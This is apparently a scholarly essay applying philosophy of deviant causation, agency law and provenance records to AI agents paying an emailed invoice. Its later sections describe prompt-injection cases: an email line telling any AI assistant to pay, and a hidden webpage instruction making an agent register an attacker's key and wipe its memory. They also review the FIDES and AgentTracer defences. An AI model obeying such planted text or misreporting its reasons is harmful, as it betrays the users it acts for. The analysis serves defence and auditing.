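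How much control an agent has depends on what we count as success. In another of Shepherd's examples, Bill aims 100 darts at the bullseye. He hits it with 11, gets 46 within an inch of it and gets 82 within five inches.

The definition of non-deviant causation uses five elements. $J$ is the agent and $P$ is the plan, by which Shepherd means any mental state of the agent that sets a goal and helps to move the agent towards it. $T$ is the actual situation, and $C$ is a set of situations that includes $T$ and others like it. $L$ is how closely the behaviour in $T$ matches the plan. The causation is non-deviant, relative to $C$, if and only if:

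- (a) $L$ is within a sufficiently normal range for $J$ across $C$;
- (b) the causal pathways that produced the behaviour in $T$ lead $J$ to $L$ with sufficient frequency when $J$ takes them in $C$;
- (c) $P$ is among the causes of the behaviour.

The normal-range requirement excludes Frankie's home run, which was far better than his usual results. The pathway requirement excludes routes that happened to work once. The last requirement excludes successes that the plan did nothing to bring about.

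In the invoice case, the goal of getting the plumber paid replaces $P$, and a payment counts as a success if the money reaches the right payee. The figures here are invented. Suppose $C$ contains 10,000 situations with the same request and model but different user payment histories. In 9,900 of them, the agent copies the account number from the invoice into a payment call. In the other 100, the attachment crashes the software and the recovery routine repeats the last transfer on file. When the agent copies the number, the money reaches the right payee in 97 of every 100 situations, because the agent sometimes misreads the number. When the routine repeats the last transfer, the money reaches the right payee in only 3 of the 100, because that transfer usually went to someone else.

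The overall rate of success is

$$\frac{0.97 \times 9{,}900 + 0.03 \times 100}{10{,}000} = \frac{9{,}606}{10{,}000} \approx 0.96$$

Paying the right person is therefore normal for this agent, and a correct payment meets requirement (a) whichever pathway produced it. Both payments also meet requirement (c), since the agent opened the email in order to pay the plumber. Only requirement (b) separates them:

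$$f(\text{copying}) = \frac{97}{100}, \qquad f(\text{repeating}) = \frac{3}{100}$$

Here $f$ is the share of situations in which a pathway succeeds, out of those in which the agent takes it. Copying meets the condition on any sensible reading of "sufficient frequency", but repeating does not.

Shepherd doesn't say what success rate is sufficient, and one of his replies to critics makes it harder to choose one. He considers an agent whose planned behaviour succeeds only 4 percent of the time. If the successes and failures come about through the same pathway, he counts them all as non-deviant, since sometimes the best an agent can do is put itself in a position to succeed. On that view, a rate of 3 percent can only be too low relative to something else, such as the 97 percent that the same agent achieves by copying.

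### Choosing the circumstances

The verdict also depends on which situations belong to $C$. Shepherd gives the example of Tormund, who is anxious but well rested. His success looks abnormal compared with other occasions when he is anxious, but normal compared with other occasions when he is well rested. To solve this, Shepherd starts from Tormund's actual situation, includes every relevant causal factor at once, and then models how that situation might have varied.

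In the invoice case, this leaves an awkward choice. The last transfer on file is certainly a relevant causal factor, because it determines where the recovery routine sends the money. In the actual situation, it was last year's payment to the same plumber. If we hold that fact fixed, the routine pays the right person every time. If we also require the right amount, and let the amount on the new invoice vary, its rate falls again. These figures are invented too:

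| What we hold fixed | What counts as success | Success after a crash |
|---|---|---|
| The request | Right payee | 3 of 100 |
| The request and the last transfer on file | Right payee | 100 of 100 |
| The request and the last transfer on file | Right payee and right amount | 8 of 100 |

With the choices in the middle row, the accidental payment passes Shepherd's test. He accepts a similar result in his own example, in which an angel balancing on the head of a pin intends to fall but has no control over how it moves. Any movement will make it fall, so Shepherd counts whatever it does as a non-deviant success. This result is harder to accept for the crash. He could reply that the last transfer might easily have gone to someone else, so a good model of the situation should let it vary. That seems right, but the definition doesn't specify which facts might easily have been different.

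An auditor can limit this freedom by choosing the set before looking at the disputed payment. The auditor could draw it from the inboxes, payment histories and faults that the operator expects the agent to encounter. Someone who chooses the set afterwards can probably find one that supports the verdict they want.

Shepherd also holds the agent's plan fixed across all the situations, which leaves another gap that a better choice of situations will not close. The agent that pays because of a line in the plumber's email is an example. If only honest tradesmen write such lines, obeying them reaches the right payee nearly every time, and the request was among the causes because it led the agent to open the inbox. This payment meets all three requirements if we treat the user's goal as the plan. To find the fault, an auditor who varies the surroundings must also change the request, as Bishop's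 condition requires, and see whether the agent still pays. Shepherd also says that he doesn't mean his account to cover tertiary deviance, so it does not resolve the case of Fred's lucky test answer.

### Doubts about a general solution

The difficulty of choosing circumstances gives some support to Keil's view that there is no natural difference between normal and deviant chains. He compares deviant chains to a medicine's side effects, which differ from its main effect only in being unwanted.

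Shepherd's comparison sets fit this picture to some extent, since someone has to choose them. But once an auditor has chosen a set, whether a pathway succeeds 97 times in it or 3 times is a matter of fact. Keil also limits what people may say afterwards about how they meant something to happen. He thinks the agent's prior state of mind fixed what the agent would have answered if someone who knew the future had asked about the complication.

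Di Nucci goes further and recommends that we stop repairing the causal theory of action and build on Frankfurt's idea of guidance instead. He argues that every deviant case troubles us because the agent lacks control, which suggests that control is necessary for intentional action. If it is, then causal theorists, as he describes them, are wrong that the right mental states in an action's history are enough.

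Di Nucci's argument is strong against the simple theory that Davidson started from, but weaker against Bishop or Shepherd, who try to explain control in causal terms. Di Nucci allows that guidance may consist of causal mechanisms, but he denies that these mechanisms must include mental states whose content matches the action. He leaves a full account of guidance for elsewhere.

In *On deviant causal chains* (2009), Tännsjö maintains that a causal theory of action needs no general criterion for excluding deviant chains. His view has some support, because philosophers hardly ever disagree about whether the climber acted intentionally, only about what makes that verdict correct. But a bank or an insurer has to apply a rule to thousands of payments and can't wait for people to judge each one on its merits.

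### Goals and knowledge instead of causes

Teleologists such as Sehon and George Wilson don't appeal to causal chains. They explain an action by the goal towards which the agent directed it, and deny that this explanation is causal. Some of them identify the goal through counterfactuals like Guido Löhrer and Sehon's about Mary and the asparagus.

In *Intentional Action, Deviance, and Causation*, Barry (2009) argues that explaining actions by the agent's goals doesn't avoid the problem of deviant chains, because wherever an intention causes its result in the wrong way, the goal also explains the result in the wrong way. He argues against the view, which he finds in Wilson and Ginet, that it is enough for the agent to intend that particular movement to bring about the goal. In his example, Andy, a terrible basketball player who believes he is good, throws the ball wildly, intending to score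 with that throw. An onlooker laughs so hard that he falls against a switch and turns on a fan, which blows the ball into the hoop. Andy had the required intention about his throw, but he didn't score intentionally.

A teleologist who relies on counterfactuals has a better answer, since Andy would have missed on almost any other day. This answer is close to Shepherd's. Sehon has noticed the resemblance and objects that causal theorists who appeal to reliability are bringing in goals under another name. Shepherd replies that he measures how reliably one fixed plan leads to its result and doesn't ask how the agent would respond to other reasons.

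In *Abweichende Kausalketten, abwegige Handlungsverläufe und die Rückkehr teleologischer Handlungserklärungen*, Löhrer (2006) judges the dispute to be a stalemate. Causal theorists lack a causal account of deviance, and teleologists have difficulty with counterfactual situations. An auditor doesn't have to settle the dispute, because both sides give her reason to find out what the agent would have done in different circumstances.

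Followers of Anscombe rely on practical knowledge, which is a person's knowledge, without observation, of what she is doing and why. *Deviant Formal Causation* (Paul 2011) explains how this is meant to exclude deviant chains. On this view, the agent's knowledge makes a series of movements into the action that it is, which Aristotelians call being its formal cause, rather than setting off a separate event that might come about in some other way. Paul borrows an example from Mele in which a philosopher intends to knock over a glass to distract his commentator, and the intention upsets him so much that his hand shakes and knocks it over. He had no practical knowledge of the shaking as a way of distracting anyone, so on this view it wasn't an action.

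Paul argues that the practical knowledge condition counts too many actions as intentional. Two gardeners pump water into a house's tank, and both know that the water is poisoned and that the people inside will drink it. One wants to kill them. The other only wants his wages and doesn't care whether they die. The gardeners make the same movements and know the same things about what they are doing, but only the first aims to poison anyone. If knowledge determines which action someone performs, the indifferent gardener has also poisoned the people intentionally. Paul calls this "deviant formal causation".

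She considers distinguishing the gardeners by their desires but rejects this because a person can welcome a side effect without aiming at it. She proposes instead that an intention is a commitment to bring something about, which we can often detect by imagining a threat to the outcome. If the people in the house switched to bottled water, the murderous gardener would look for another way to poison them, while the indifferent gardener would do nothing. If the pump broke, however, the indifferent gardener would look for another way to fill the tank, because he needs to fill it to earn his pay.

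The same test can be applied to an agent whose supplier earns a fee on each transfer. Suppose two agents pay the plumber, and both could correctly report that the payment settles the bill and earns the fee. If a free way to pay then appeared, an agent working for the user would have no reason to avoid it, while an agent after the fee would keep to the old way or find an excuse to. Paul warns that it may be impossible in practice to work out exactly what someone is committed to, and that sometimes there is no definite answer.

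### What a record could establish

Most of these conditions depend on more than the events that took place. The table covers only records that are complete and have correct causal links. Records of many similar runs can help estimate how often a pathway succeeds, but the record of a single run can't.

| Condition | Could a record of what happened establish it? | Facts about what would have happened that an auditor also needs |
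|---|---|---|
| The intention is the proximate cause | Yes, if the record identifies the intention and every step after it | None |
| The result follows the plan | In part: it can show that events matched a written plan | Whether the plan guided the events, and whether the route was reliable |
| The agent would have gone ahead knowing of the complication | No | What the agent would have done with that knowledge |
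| The behaviour is sensitive to the intention | No | What the agent would have done with a different intention |
| The agent guides the behaviour | In part: it can show corrections the agent made | Which corrections the agent would have made if necessary |
| The cause is proportional to the effect | No | Whether a more general cause would have been enough |
| The intention directs attention | In part: it can show which target and response the agent connected | Whether the agent could have connected others |
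| Success is within the agent's normal range | No | How often the agent would succeed in similar circumstances |
| The pathway usually leads to such success | No | How often the pathway would succeed in similar circumstances |
| The plan is among the causes | Yes | None |
| The agent directed the behaviour towards the goal | No | What the agent would have done if the goal had required something else |
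| The agent has practical knowledge of the action | In part: it can show what the agent reported | Whether the agent would have made an extra effort if something had threatened the outcome |

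## What changes when the chain runs through another agent?

Philosophers devised most of their conditions for a person who intends something and then does it. When a user asks an AI agent to pay the plumber, the user intends the payment but the agent makes it. A small literature covers second-agent chains, in which one agent's intention leads to the intended result through another agent's intentional action. John Bishop, who called these chains "heteromesial", thought the whole causal theory of action depended on handling them.

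### The neurophysiologist and the wire-holder

In 1979, Christopher Peacocke imagined a neurophysiologist who can read a patient's intentions from the brain. When the patient intends to raise an arm, the neurophysiologist detects this, decides to make it happen, and stimulates the nerves leading to the muscles, so the arm rises as the patient intended.

This chain passes the sensitivity test. If the patient had intended to raise the arm more slowly, or to raise the other one, the neurophysiologist would have produced that movement instead. But most philosophers who discuss the case deny that the patient raised the arm. Peacocke's reason is that people must originate their own actions. Bishop's is that how the body moves is wholly up to the neurophysiologist, even if his general policy, which he could drop at any time, is to match the patient's intentions. Buckareff (2025) quotes Bishop's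 reason with approval in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*.

Bishop contrasts this with a patient whose artificial nerve has snapped. An assistant holds the two ends together until someone can solder them, and meanwhile the patient moves about as usual. The patient clearly acts here, with some help. But the review *Natural Agency, by John Bishop* points out that the movements depend on the patient's intentions in both cases, so sensitivity can't explain the difference.

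Peacocke stipulated that the chain must not run through another person's intentions. Jesús Aguilar, in *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance*, calls this arbitrary. Causal theorists already let the chain run through nerves and wires, so they need to explain why it may not run through a person. The stipulation also seems to exclude the assistant, who holds the wires intentionally.

### Where the feedback goes

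In 1989, Bishop proposed a different solution. People adjust most actions as they perform them, using information about how their limbs are moving. This information still reaches the patient's brain when the assistant holds the wires, but when the neurophysiologist takes over, he monitors the arm and corrects its course himself.

Bishop built this into a full definition of a basic intentional action, which is something a person does without having to do anything else first, such as raising an arm. A person performs such an action if and only if:

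- the person has a basic intention to do it;
- having this intention causes the person to produce behaviour of the kind the action consists in;
- the mechanism between the intention and the behaviour satisfies the sensitivity condition;
- if this mechanism involves feedback, the signal returns to the person's own central mental processes, if it returns to anyone's.

The final "if" clauses matter because a movement can be an action even if it is too quick for feedback, or if the body corrects it without the signal reaching anyone's mind.

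In one of Aguilar's two counterexamples, the neurophysiologist also passes information about the arm back to the patient's brain. Bishop lets the assistant carry signals from the brain to the muscles, so he has no good reason to deny that a second agent could carry them the other way. The patient gets the feedback, so the definition counts the movement as the patient's action, even though the neurophysiologist still decides whether the arm moves.

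The other counterexample involves no second agent. A patient steers a limb by watching it through an arrangement of mirrors and fake images, and happens to move it as intended. The intention causes the movement, the mechanism is sensitive, and the feedback goes to nobody else, but the patient succeeds by accident. Such illusions are possible. In a 1963 experiment by T. I. Nielsen, people saw someone else's hand moving in step with their own, and firmly believed that it was theirs and that they were guiding it. Bishop could require the feedback to come from the movement itself, but Aguilar thinks that spelling this out would bring back the problem of deviance, this time in how people acquire information.

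The reviewer argues that Bishop's condition also excludes too much. Suppose the assistant has to keep adjusting his grip as the patient moves, so that the feedback goes to him "as well as (or instead of)" the patient. He is still only helping, much like a soldered-in device that adjusts itself. Only the "instead of" version is a problem for Bishop's condition, because in the other version the patient still gets the feedback. But it is less obvious that a patient who gets no feedback is in control.

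These objections suggest that receiving news about a movement is different from controlling it. This distinction also applies to paying the plumber's invoice. The bank's confirmation goes to the agent, which reports to the user, so the user is like Aguilar's patient with the relayed signals. An accurate report lets the user complain or cancel, but it doesn't show that the user's goal guided the payment.

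### Steering a decision

Buckareff applies second-agent deviance to decisions, in response to an example from Derk Pereboom. In the example, Professor Plum is deciding whether to murder Ms White. Just before he starts to deliberate, neuroscientists press a button that makes his reasoning more selfish, knowing that he will then decide to kill her. Pereboom holds that Plum acts intentionally but isn't morally responsible. He then argues, through a series of more ordinary cases, that nobody would be responsible if earlier causes determined all our decisions.

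Buckareff replies that Plum doesn't even act intentionally. On his account, an agent acts intentionally only if he starts the process by forming an intention in response to reasons, then guides it until the intention succeeds. Plum starts the process by intending to make up his mind, but the neuroscientists guide the rest, so the path from that intention to his intention to kill runs through what they want. Buckareff sees the same structure in Peacocke's case.

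Buckareff thinks second-agent deviance can occur even when the two agents' intentions differ. In another of his examples, Maria intends to donate to Oxfam, and a neuroscientist called Mary intervenes to ensure that Maria donates to some famine relief organization. A device that carries out someone's intentions only when they suit its designer would have the same effect as a human intervener, because it implements the designer's intentions by proxy.

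Some interventions are different. A brain implant that replaces damaged tissue and lets Plum make decisions is part of Plum. Even the neuroscientists would resemble the implant if they had pledged to help Plum achieve his goals regardless of what they wanted, although they would then share responsibility for his decisions.

Buckareff's claim that Plum makes no decision at all is rather strong. He stresses that the neuroscientists can guarantee the result, but he also says it would make no difference if they had only made it more likely. If a scheming friend plies a man with drink to make him more likely to sign a bad contract, the man surely still makes a decision, though a bad one. Buckareff would have to explain why the button is different from the drink. His distinction between helping a process along and steering it towards one's own end doesn't depend on that explanation, and it is the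 part of his argument more useful for thinking about AI agents.

### The two links of delegation

None of these philosophers discusses AI agents, and their verdict on the neurophysiologist doesn't directly apply to them. The patient was supposed to be performing a basic action. The user's basic action is typing the request, and the agent makes the transfer later. Aguilar sets aside ordinary dealings between people as a different kind of case, because in them one person's action leads another person to act. A request to an AI agent is more like these dealings than like the neurophysiologist's intervention.

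The user therefore has only indirect control over the payment. Bishop thought indirect control was not enough for raising one's own arm, but it is enough for paying a bill. Shepherd defines indirect control as control over one thing by way of another that doesn't include it. He argues that it need not be weaker than direct control, although extra steps often add chances to fail. Someone who asks a reliable agent to pay a bill may have more control over whether the plumber gets paid than someone who copies out a long account number by hand.

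The agent resembles the neurophysiologist in that it works out what the user intends and then selects an action to match. Users want agents to do this, so a delegated payment can't be deviant merely because a second agent is involved. We have to look at the link from the user's intention to the goal the agent takes up, and at the link from that goal to the agent's action.

Suppose the inbox contains invoices from two plumbers, and the agent decides to pay the wrong one. It may carry out this goal without error, but the link between the user's intention and the agent's goal has failed. When the attachment crashed the software and a recovery routine repeated last year's transfer, the agent had the right goal, but the link from the goal to the payment failed. Two failures can also cancel out, as when an agent chooses the wrong plumber and then mixes up the account numbers. It might then pay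 the right plumber, and anyone comparing only the request with the payment would not notice either error.

If we substitute the agent's goal for a person's intention, the philosophers' conditions apply with little change to the link between goal and action. The link between the user's intention and the agent's goal is closer to tertiary deviance, since it concerns how the agent came by its goal. But here the user has to convey the goal to another party, usually in a sentence or two, and the law has long dealt with this situation. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), part of an influential summary of American agency law, an agent has "actual authority" if, when it acts, it reasonably believes from what the principal has conveyed that the principal wants it to act that way. The agent therefore doesn't have to guess at wishes the user never expressed.

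For lawsuits over harm by AI agents, *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) similarly distinguishes an agent that uses unauthorized means to the user's goal from one that has substituted a different goal. In one example, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While the man slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Yao treats this as an unauthorized means, provided that the log records the sponsorship as a step towards getting him into Davos.

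To classify a harmful step, Yao would have courts put four questions to the log:

1. Did a human set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of declared subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the step, as means to end?
3. Did the step fall within the agent's declared capabilities and permissions?
4. Did the agent take a high-risk step, such as an irreversible one, without asking for confirmation?

Asking about means and ends is the main way to separate the two kinds of failure, and it suits the Davos case, where the agent's route was visible and strange. It helps less when the agent pays the plumber because of a line in his email. The log still contains a request to pay the invoice, a search, and a payment, and each step looks like a means to the next. Yao's rule would connect the payment to the user's goal even though another goal guided it.

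### Informing the agent or redirecting it

A third party's intention can help cause an agent's action, and can even aim at that exact action, without displacing the user's intention. For example, an honest plumber writes an invoice to get paid. When his customer's agent correctly pays it, the plumber's intention is one of the causes of the payment, but he hasn't hijacked the agent.

Pereboom mentions a person who learns that the home team has lost and then reasons more selfishly. Pereboom and Buckareff agree that the person still exercises agency. Buckareff distinguishes the news from the neuroscientists' button because the person is responding to features of the environment and nobody is using the news to bring about a chosen outcome.

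A third party's intent to steer the outcome is not enough to show that an agent has stopped pursuing the user's goal. For example, a thief who changes the account number on an invoice intends a specific outcome and may be almost certain of getting it. But the agent that pays the thief still has the same goal. It is responding to false information in its environment, and would stop if it learned that the number was false.

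Buckareff's contrast is hard to apply to a language model because everything reaches the model as text, so reading a message and undergoing an intervention are not clearly separate events. How the agent uses each piece of text is a better guide. The plumber's intention supplies information if the agent uses his words to work out how to achieve a goal it got from the user, and would disregard them if they were irrelevant to that goal. His intention displaces the user's if his words determine what the agent is trying to achieve.

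The grammar of a message doesn't reliably show whether an agent used it as information or let it set the agent's goal. "Please use my new account" is phrased as an instruction, but an agent can treat it as a claim about where the plumber banks, check it, and act on it for the user's sake. The agent can also treat the line telling any AI assistant to pay at once as a sign that the bill is urgent, and pay promptly because the user wants the bill paid. But if the agent would have paid even if the user had asked only for a list of unpaid bills, it has let the line set its goal.

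Users can also let someone else set the goal. Under the American Law Institute's rules, an agent must follow lawful instructions from the principal and from "persons designated by the principal". If the user had asked the agent to do whatever the accountant's latest email requested, the accountant's instructions would set the agent's immediate goal, and following them would still serve the user. The user gave the plumber no such authority. Under similar rules, an agent may appoint a subagent only if it has authority to do so, and it remains responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. When an AI agent passes the payment to a second AI agent, it adds another point at which one goal can replace another.

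Software between the agent and the bank can also either help or steer. A payment gateway that forwards every valid call is like the assistant holding the wires. But the agent's supplier could program the gateway to forward only payments that earn the supplier a fee. That gateway would be close to Buckareff's device, which carries out one party's intentions only when they suit another's. If the plumber's payment happens to earn a fee, it goes through exactly as it would have through the first gateway.

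### Serving a purpose of the employer

Courts already have to decide whom someone was acting for, because an employer is liable for harm an employee wrongfully causes within the scope of employment. Under Section 7.07 of the Restatement, an employee acts within that scope when performing assigned work or doing something else under the employer's control. Separate conduct falls outside it if the employee doesn't intend it "to serve any purpose of the employer".

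In *Tiffany Vargas et al. v. Riverbend Management LLC*, Justice Horton (2024), writing for Maine's highest court, applied this test to an incident at a McDonald's drive-through. A customer asked for a cup of ice, and an employee told her she would have to go round again. A few minutes later, in the car park, she greeted him by name, and he swore at her and her companion and shouted a racial slur. He was at work and under his employer's control at the time, but the court held that this alone didn't make the company that owned the restaurant liable. It upheld the trial court's finding that the slur wasn't meant to serve the restaurant, so the company wasn't liable. The job was part of the slur's causal history, much as a request is part of the causal history of everything an agent does in a run, but the court also required a purpose of serving the employer.

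Under the opinion, a court should consider as evidence both what the employee subjectively intended and the conduct itself, which may be so extreme that it can't reasonably have been meant to serve the employer. It should then compare the conduct with the employer's interests, including whether the employer had a policy against such behaviour and enforced it, had tolerated similar behaviour before, or had reason to expect this from the employee. The restaurant company had a zero-tolerance policy and trained its staff in it, had received no earlier complaints about the man, and dismissed him within a week.

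Courts may classify parts of the same episode differently, as an example from the official commentary, quoted by Horton, shows. A junior manager at a fast-food restaurant, whose job includes handling complaints, loses his temper with a customer and slams his fist into a stack of trays, one of which injures the customer. That act is within the scope of his employment, but following the customer into the car park and assaulting him would be outside it. Yao likewise wants courts to classify the step that did the harm, not the whole incident.

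An employee who is careless, makes a mistake or even disregards instructions can still be acting within the scope of employment, so the law treats an act's purpose separately from whether the act was permitted or succeeded. By analogy, an agent that misread the amount or ignored the user's limit could still have been working for the user.

The analogy is limited because Section 7.07 covers employees, whose employers control or have the right to control how they work. A user who says "pay the plumber" leaves the method to the agent, and Yao thinks this is closer to hiring an independent contractor. He still borrows the related idea of a "frolic", in which an employee abandons the job for purposes of his own. If an AI agent similarly substitutes a new goal, he proposes that the developer should be liable for a defective product and the user should not be liable.

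The words "any purpose" also make the legal test easy to pass. An agent that paid partly to help the user and partly to earn its supplier a fee would satisfy it, even if it chose the payment method because of the fee. Some scholars also criticize how the test affects who gets compensation. Geistfeld (2024), in *Reformulating Vicarious Liability in Terms of Basic Tort Doctrine*, objects that it almost always prevents victims of workplace sexual assault from recovering damages from the employer, even when the job created the conditions for the assault. A court could accept that an AI agent had stopped working for its user and still have good reasons to make the user, or the company behind the agent, pay for the harm.

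The legal evidence is strongest when the conduct is outrageous. A payment of 240 euros to the right plumber serves the user's interests, so neither the act nor the user's instructions would help a court decide whether the agent paid because of the request or because of the line in the email. With a human employee, the court could hear testimony about motive. Yao thinks courts can't learn much from the inner workings of neural networks, at least for now, and would rely mainly on the interaction log.

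## What does a provenance trace record, and what can it prove?

The log of an agent's run can be a plain list of steps, like the six lines for the plumber's invoice. A list shows only the order of events. To show that one step came from another, someone has to add links between them. A court or bank that relies on those links needs to know what each one means.

### The payment as a graph

The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, published a general vocabulary for such links, *PROV-DM* (2013). It has three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, an email or an idea. An activity takes place over time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some form of responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity, so people, organizations and running software can all be agents.

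The graph below shows the invoice payment in this vocabulary. Each arrow points back from a thing to what it came from or to whoever was responsible for it.

```
request          -- wasAttributedTo -->    user
search           -- used -->               request
search result    -- wasGeneratedBy -->     search
search result    -- wasDerivedFrom -->     plumber's email
plumber's email  -- wasAttributedTo -->    plumber
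payment          -- used -->               request
payment          -- used -->               search result
payment order    -- wasGeneratedBy -->     payment
payment order    -- wasDerivedFrom -->     search result
payment          -- wasAssociatedWith -->  AI agent
AI agent         -- actedOnBehalfOf -->    user
```

Software can fill in most of these arrows automatically, because it handles every tool call and result. "wasDerivedFrom" is harder to fill in. W3C warns that an activity's output need not derive from all of its inputs. A painter may mix a colour and never put it on the canvas, and we wouldn't normally say the painting derives from that colour. Derivation requires some real influence, but the standard doesn't specify how to establish it.

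Suppose we split the plumber's email into two entities, the invoice and the line telling any AI assistant to pay at once. Both agents from the earlier example read both parts. For the agent that ignored the line, the line is like the unused paint. For the agent that obeyed it, there should be an arrow from the payment order to the line. The vocabulary can represent this difference, but whoever draws the graph has to find out whether that arrow belongs there.

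W3C defines "actedOnBehalfOf" as delegation, in which one party assigns another the authority and responsibility for an activity and keeps some responsibility for the outcome. In its example, a student acts on behalf of a supervisor, who acts on behalf of a department chair, who acts on behalf of a university. The relation records this assignment, which doesn't show whether an action served the delegator's purpose. It would stay in the graph even if the AI agent had paid because of the plumber's line, just as the man at the McDonald's drive-through was still an employee when he shouted at a customer.

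The standard also lets a record attach a "plan" to an activity, meaning the steps an agent intended to take to achieve some goals. A plan comes closer to recording purpose, but someone still has to show that the agent followed it.

Wang and colleagues distinguish between what influences an action and what supports it. A false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without giving any good reason for it. The invoice in the plumber's email supports the payment whether or not the other line in that email caused it. An auditor who finds both the email and a valid debt in the record could easily conclude that the debt explains the payment.

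### Why nearly everything descends from the request

In an ordinary accounting program, a programmer can often trace a number from the field where a clerk typed it to the transfer that uses it, and show that no other field affected that number. This is much harder with a language model because it produces each tool call from its whole context.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, had to deal with this when they built FIDES, a Microsoft system that labels data by its source. They couldn't follow labels precisely through the model, so they gave its output the combined labels of everything it had received. If the context contains the messages $m_1, \dots, m_n$, the label $\ell$ of the output is

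$$\ell(\text{output}) = \ell(m_1) \sqcup \ell(m_2) \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell(m_n)$$

where $\sqcup$ combines two labels. In one version, a label lists everyone who could have written the data, and combining two labels means merging the lists.

In the invoice case, the search call has the label {user}. Once the agent has read the email, its next call has the label {user, plumber}. The label would be the same for the correct payment of 240 euros, the mistaken payment of 204 euros, and a transfer of the user's savings to a stranger. The user is on every label because the request stays in the context.

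This kind of ancestry is better at ruling out influences. The plumber's email can't have influenced the search call, because the agent hadn't read it yet. Costa and colleagues mention research that tries to narrow the labels by finding a subset of messages that would have produced a similar response, but they leave these methods out of FIDES for simplicity.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the decision

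The simplest labels mark data only as trusted or untrusted, and anything made from a mixture is untrusted. A system can then refuse consequential actions, such as payments, whenever the call has an untrusted label. This would stop the plumber's line from triggering a payment, but it would also stop the agent from paying any invoice it had read.

FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted data from the model that chooses the actions. It stores the data in named variables and shows the model only the names. A second model, which has no tools, can read the variables and extract information from them. For a request to pay the plumber's invoice, with no limit on the amount, the run might go like this:

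1. The main model, which has seen only the user's request, searches the inbox. FIDES puts the text of the email in a variable.
2. The main model asks the second model to find the amount and the account number. FIDES stores the answers in two more variables.
3. The main model calls the payment tool and gives the names of those two variables. FIDES fills in their contents and sends the payment.

The main model never reads the plumber's line, so the line can't have prompted the payment call. This rules out one rival explanation of why the agent paid, which an ordinary trace couldn't do.

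Because of the 500-euro limit, the main model now has to know whether the amount is too high before it decides to pay, and the amount comes from an untrusted email. Costa and colleagues suggest restricting what the second model may report in such cases. If it can answer only yes or no to "Is the invoice for 500 euros or less?", the email can influence the decision by at most one bit. That much influence might be acceptable, although someone who controls the email could still cause a wrong answer.

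Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack settings. With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, the researchers counted no successful injections against either system. AgentDojo's scoring registered three against FIDES, but the researchers excluded them after examining them by hand.

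With this protection, the agent completes fewer tasks, especially in banking. The basic agent completed 98.8% of the banking tasks without checks but only 37.5% with them, while FIDES completed 52.5% with them. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES reached 56.2%. That is also the share of banking tasks in which, by the researchers' classification, the agent can choose its steps without looking at the data. A better model therefore probably wouldn't help much under the same policy. In some of the other tasks, the user asks the agent to follow instructions in a file, so the untrusted text is supposed to affect what the agent does.

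The policy for payments also has a gap. It checks the label of the call but not the labels of the values in it, so FIDES would pay the account listed on the invoice even if a thief had put the number there. Costa and colleagues note that a stricter policy could also require the values to be trusted. But then FIDES could pay an emailed invoice only if another source confirmed the account number.

A trusted label doesn't show that the agent decided well, either. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to change a password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the untrusted description of a transaction but left the amounts and dates visible. The model judged a large amount suspicious and changed the password without reading the description. The policy allowed this because no untrusted text had reached the model. In another task, a version of the system that couldn't look inside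 variables had to find the price of a New Year's gift. It correctly guessed that the gift was the only transaction dated 1 January.

FIDES also treats the model as trusted. If training had given the model a tendency to make transfers whenever it could, that tendency would not appear in any label, because the labels track only the data the system handles.

### Tracing an attack afterwards

FIDES has to be in place before the agent starts, whereas *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works from the logs of finished runs, after an auditor has noticed something wrong. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to download some software and upload it to a code repository. A hidden instruction on the download page makes the agent register an attacker's access key and later erase its own working memory. The agent does the user's task at the same time, so legitimate and malicious calls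 alternate in the log. Some of the malicious calls share no data, so an auditor who only followed data from call to call would miss the connection between them.

AgentTracer looks for the connection in the reasoning that the agent wrote down before each call. A language model extracts what each decision was based on, which operation the agent chose and what the agent expected to affect. AgentTracer discards any decision that it can't match to a successful call. It then compares each remaining decision with the user's request, using a knowledge base of what common operations normally involve. A decision counts as misaligned if the action, its target or one of its conditions goes beyond what the request allows. AgentTracer starts from the call that worried the auditor and follows misaligned decisions backwards. If they lead to outside content, it reports that content as the source of the attack.

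Yao and colleagues tested AgentTracer on 600 logs of successful attacks, mixed in with 1,800 ordinary requests and 9,000 ordinary tool calls. It found the exact point where the malicious content entered in 94.17% of cases. On average, 93.56% of the calls it included in a reconstructed attack were part of the actual attack. In a separate comparison on 100 attacks, it found the entry point 94% of the time, compared with 76% for the best existing method and 70% for the coding agent Codex reading the raw logs.

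They also ran the alignment check on 100 logs without attacks. It wrongly flagged 13 of 369 legitimate steps and correctly flagged 25 other steps that departed from the user's request. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that agents often overstep without malicious prompting.

The method depends heavily on the agent's written reasoning. When the researchers linked calls only by their order in time, accuracy on entry points fell from 91% to 74%. They acknowledge that a model's stated reasoning may be unfaithful, so they match it to calls that took place. But a match shows only that the agent did what it said it would do, and the agent may still have misreported its reasons.

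Yao and colleagues discuss a request very close to the plumber's invoice, "pay the bill in bill.txt". Under their rules, the file may supply the payee and the amount but can't add new tasks. The payment of 240 euros counts as aligned whether the agent paid because of the request or the plumber's line, since the action, payee and amount are the same. A thief's account number in the file would also pass, because the user authorized the file to name the payee. AgentTracer is therefore useful when a rival goal has led the agent to do something the user didn't ask for, but not when both goals lead to the same payment.

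### Signing the chain of authority

A trace is weak evidence if the company that keeps it could have altered it. Wang and colleagues found that few agent systems report tamper-evident records. Digital signatures can help, because a valid signature shows that the holder of a specific key approved the content and that nobody has changed it since.

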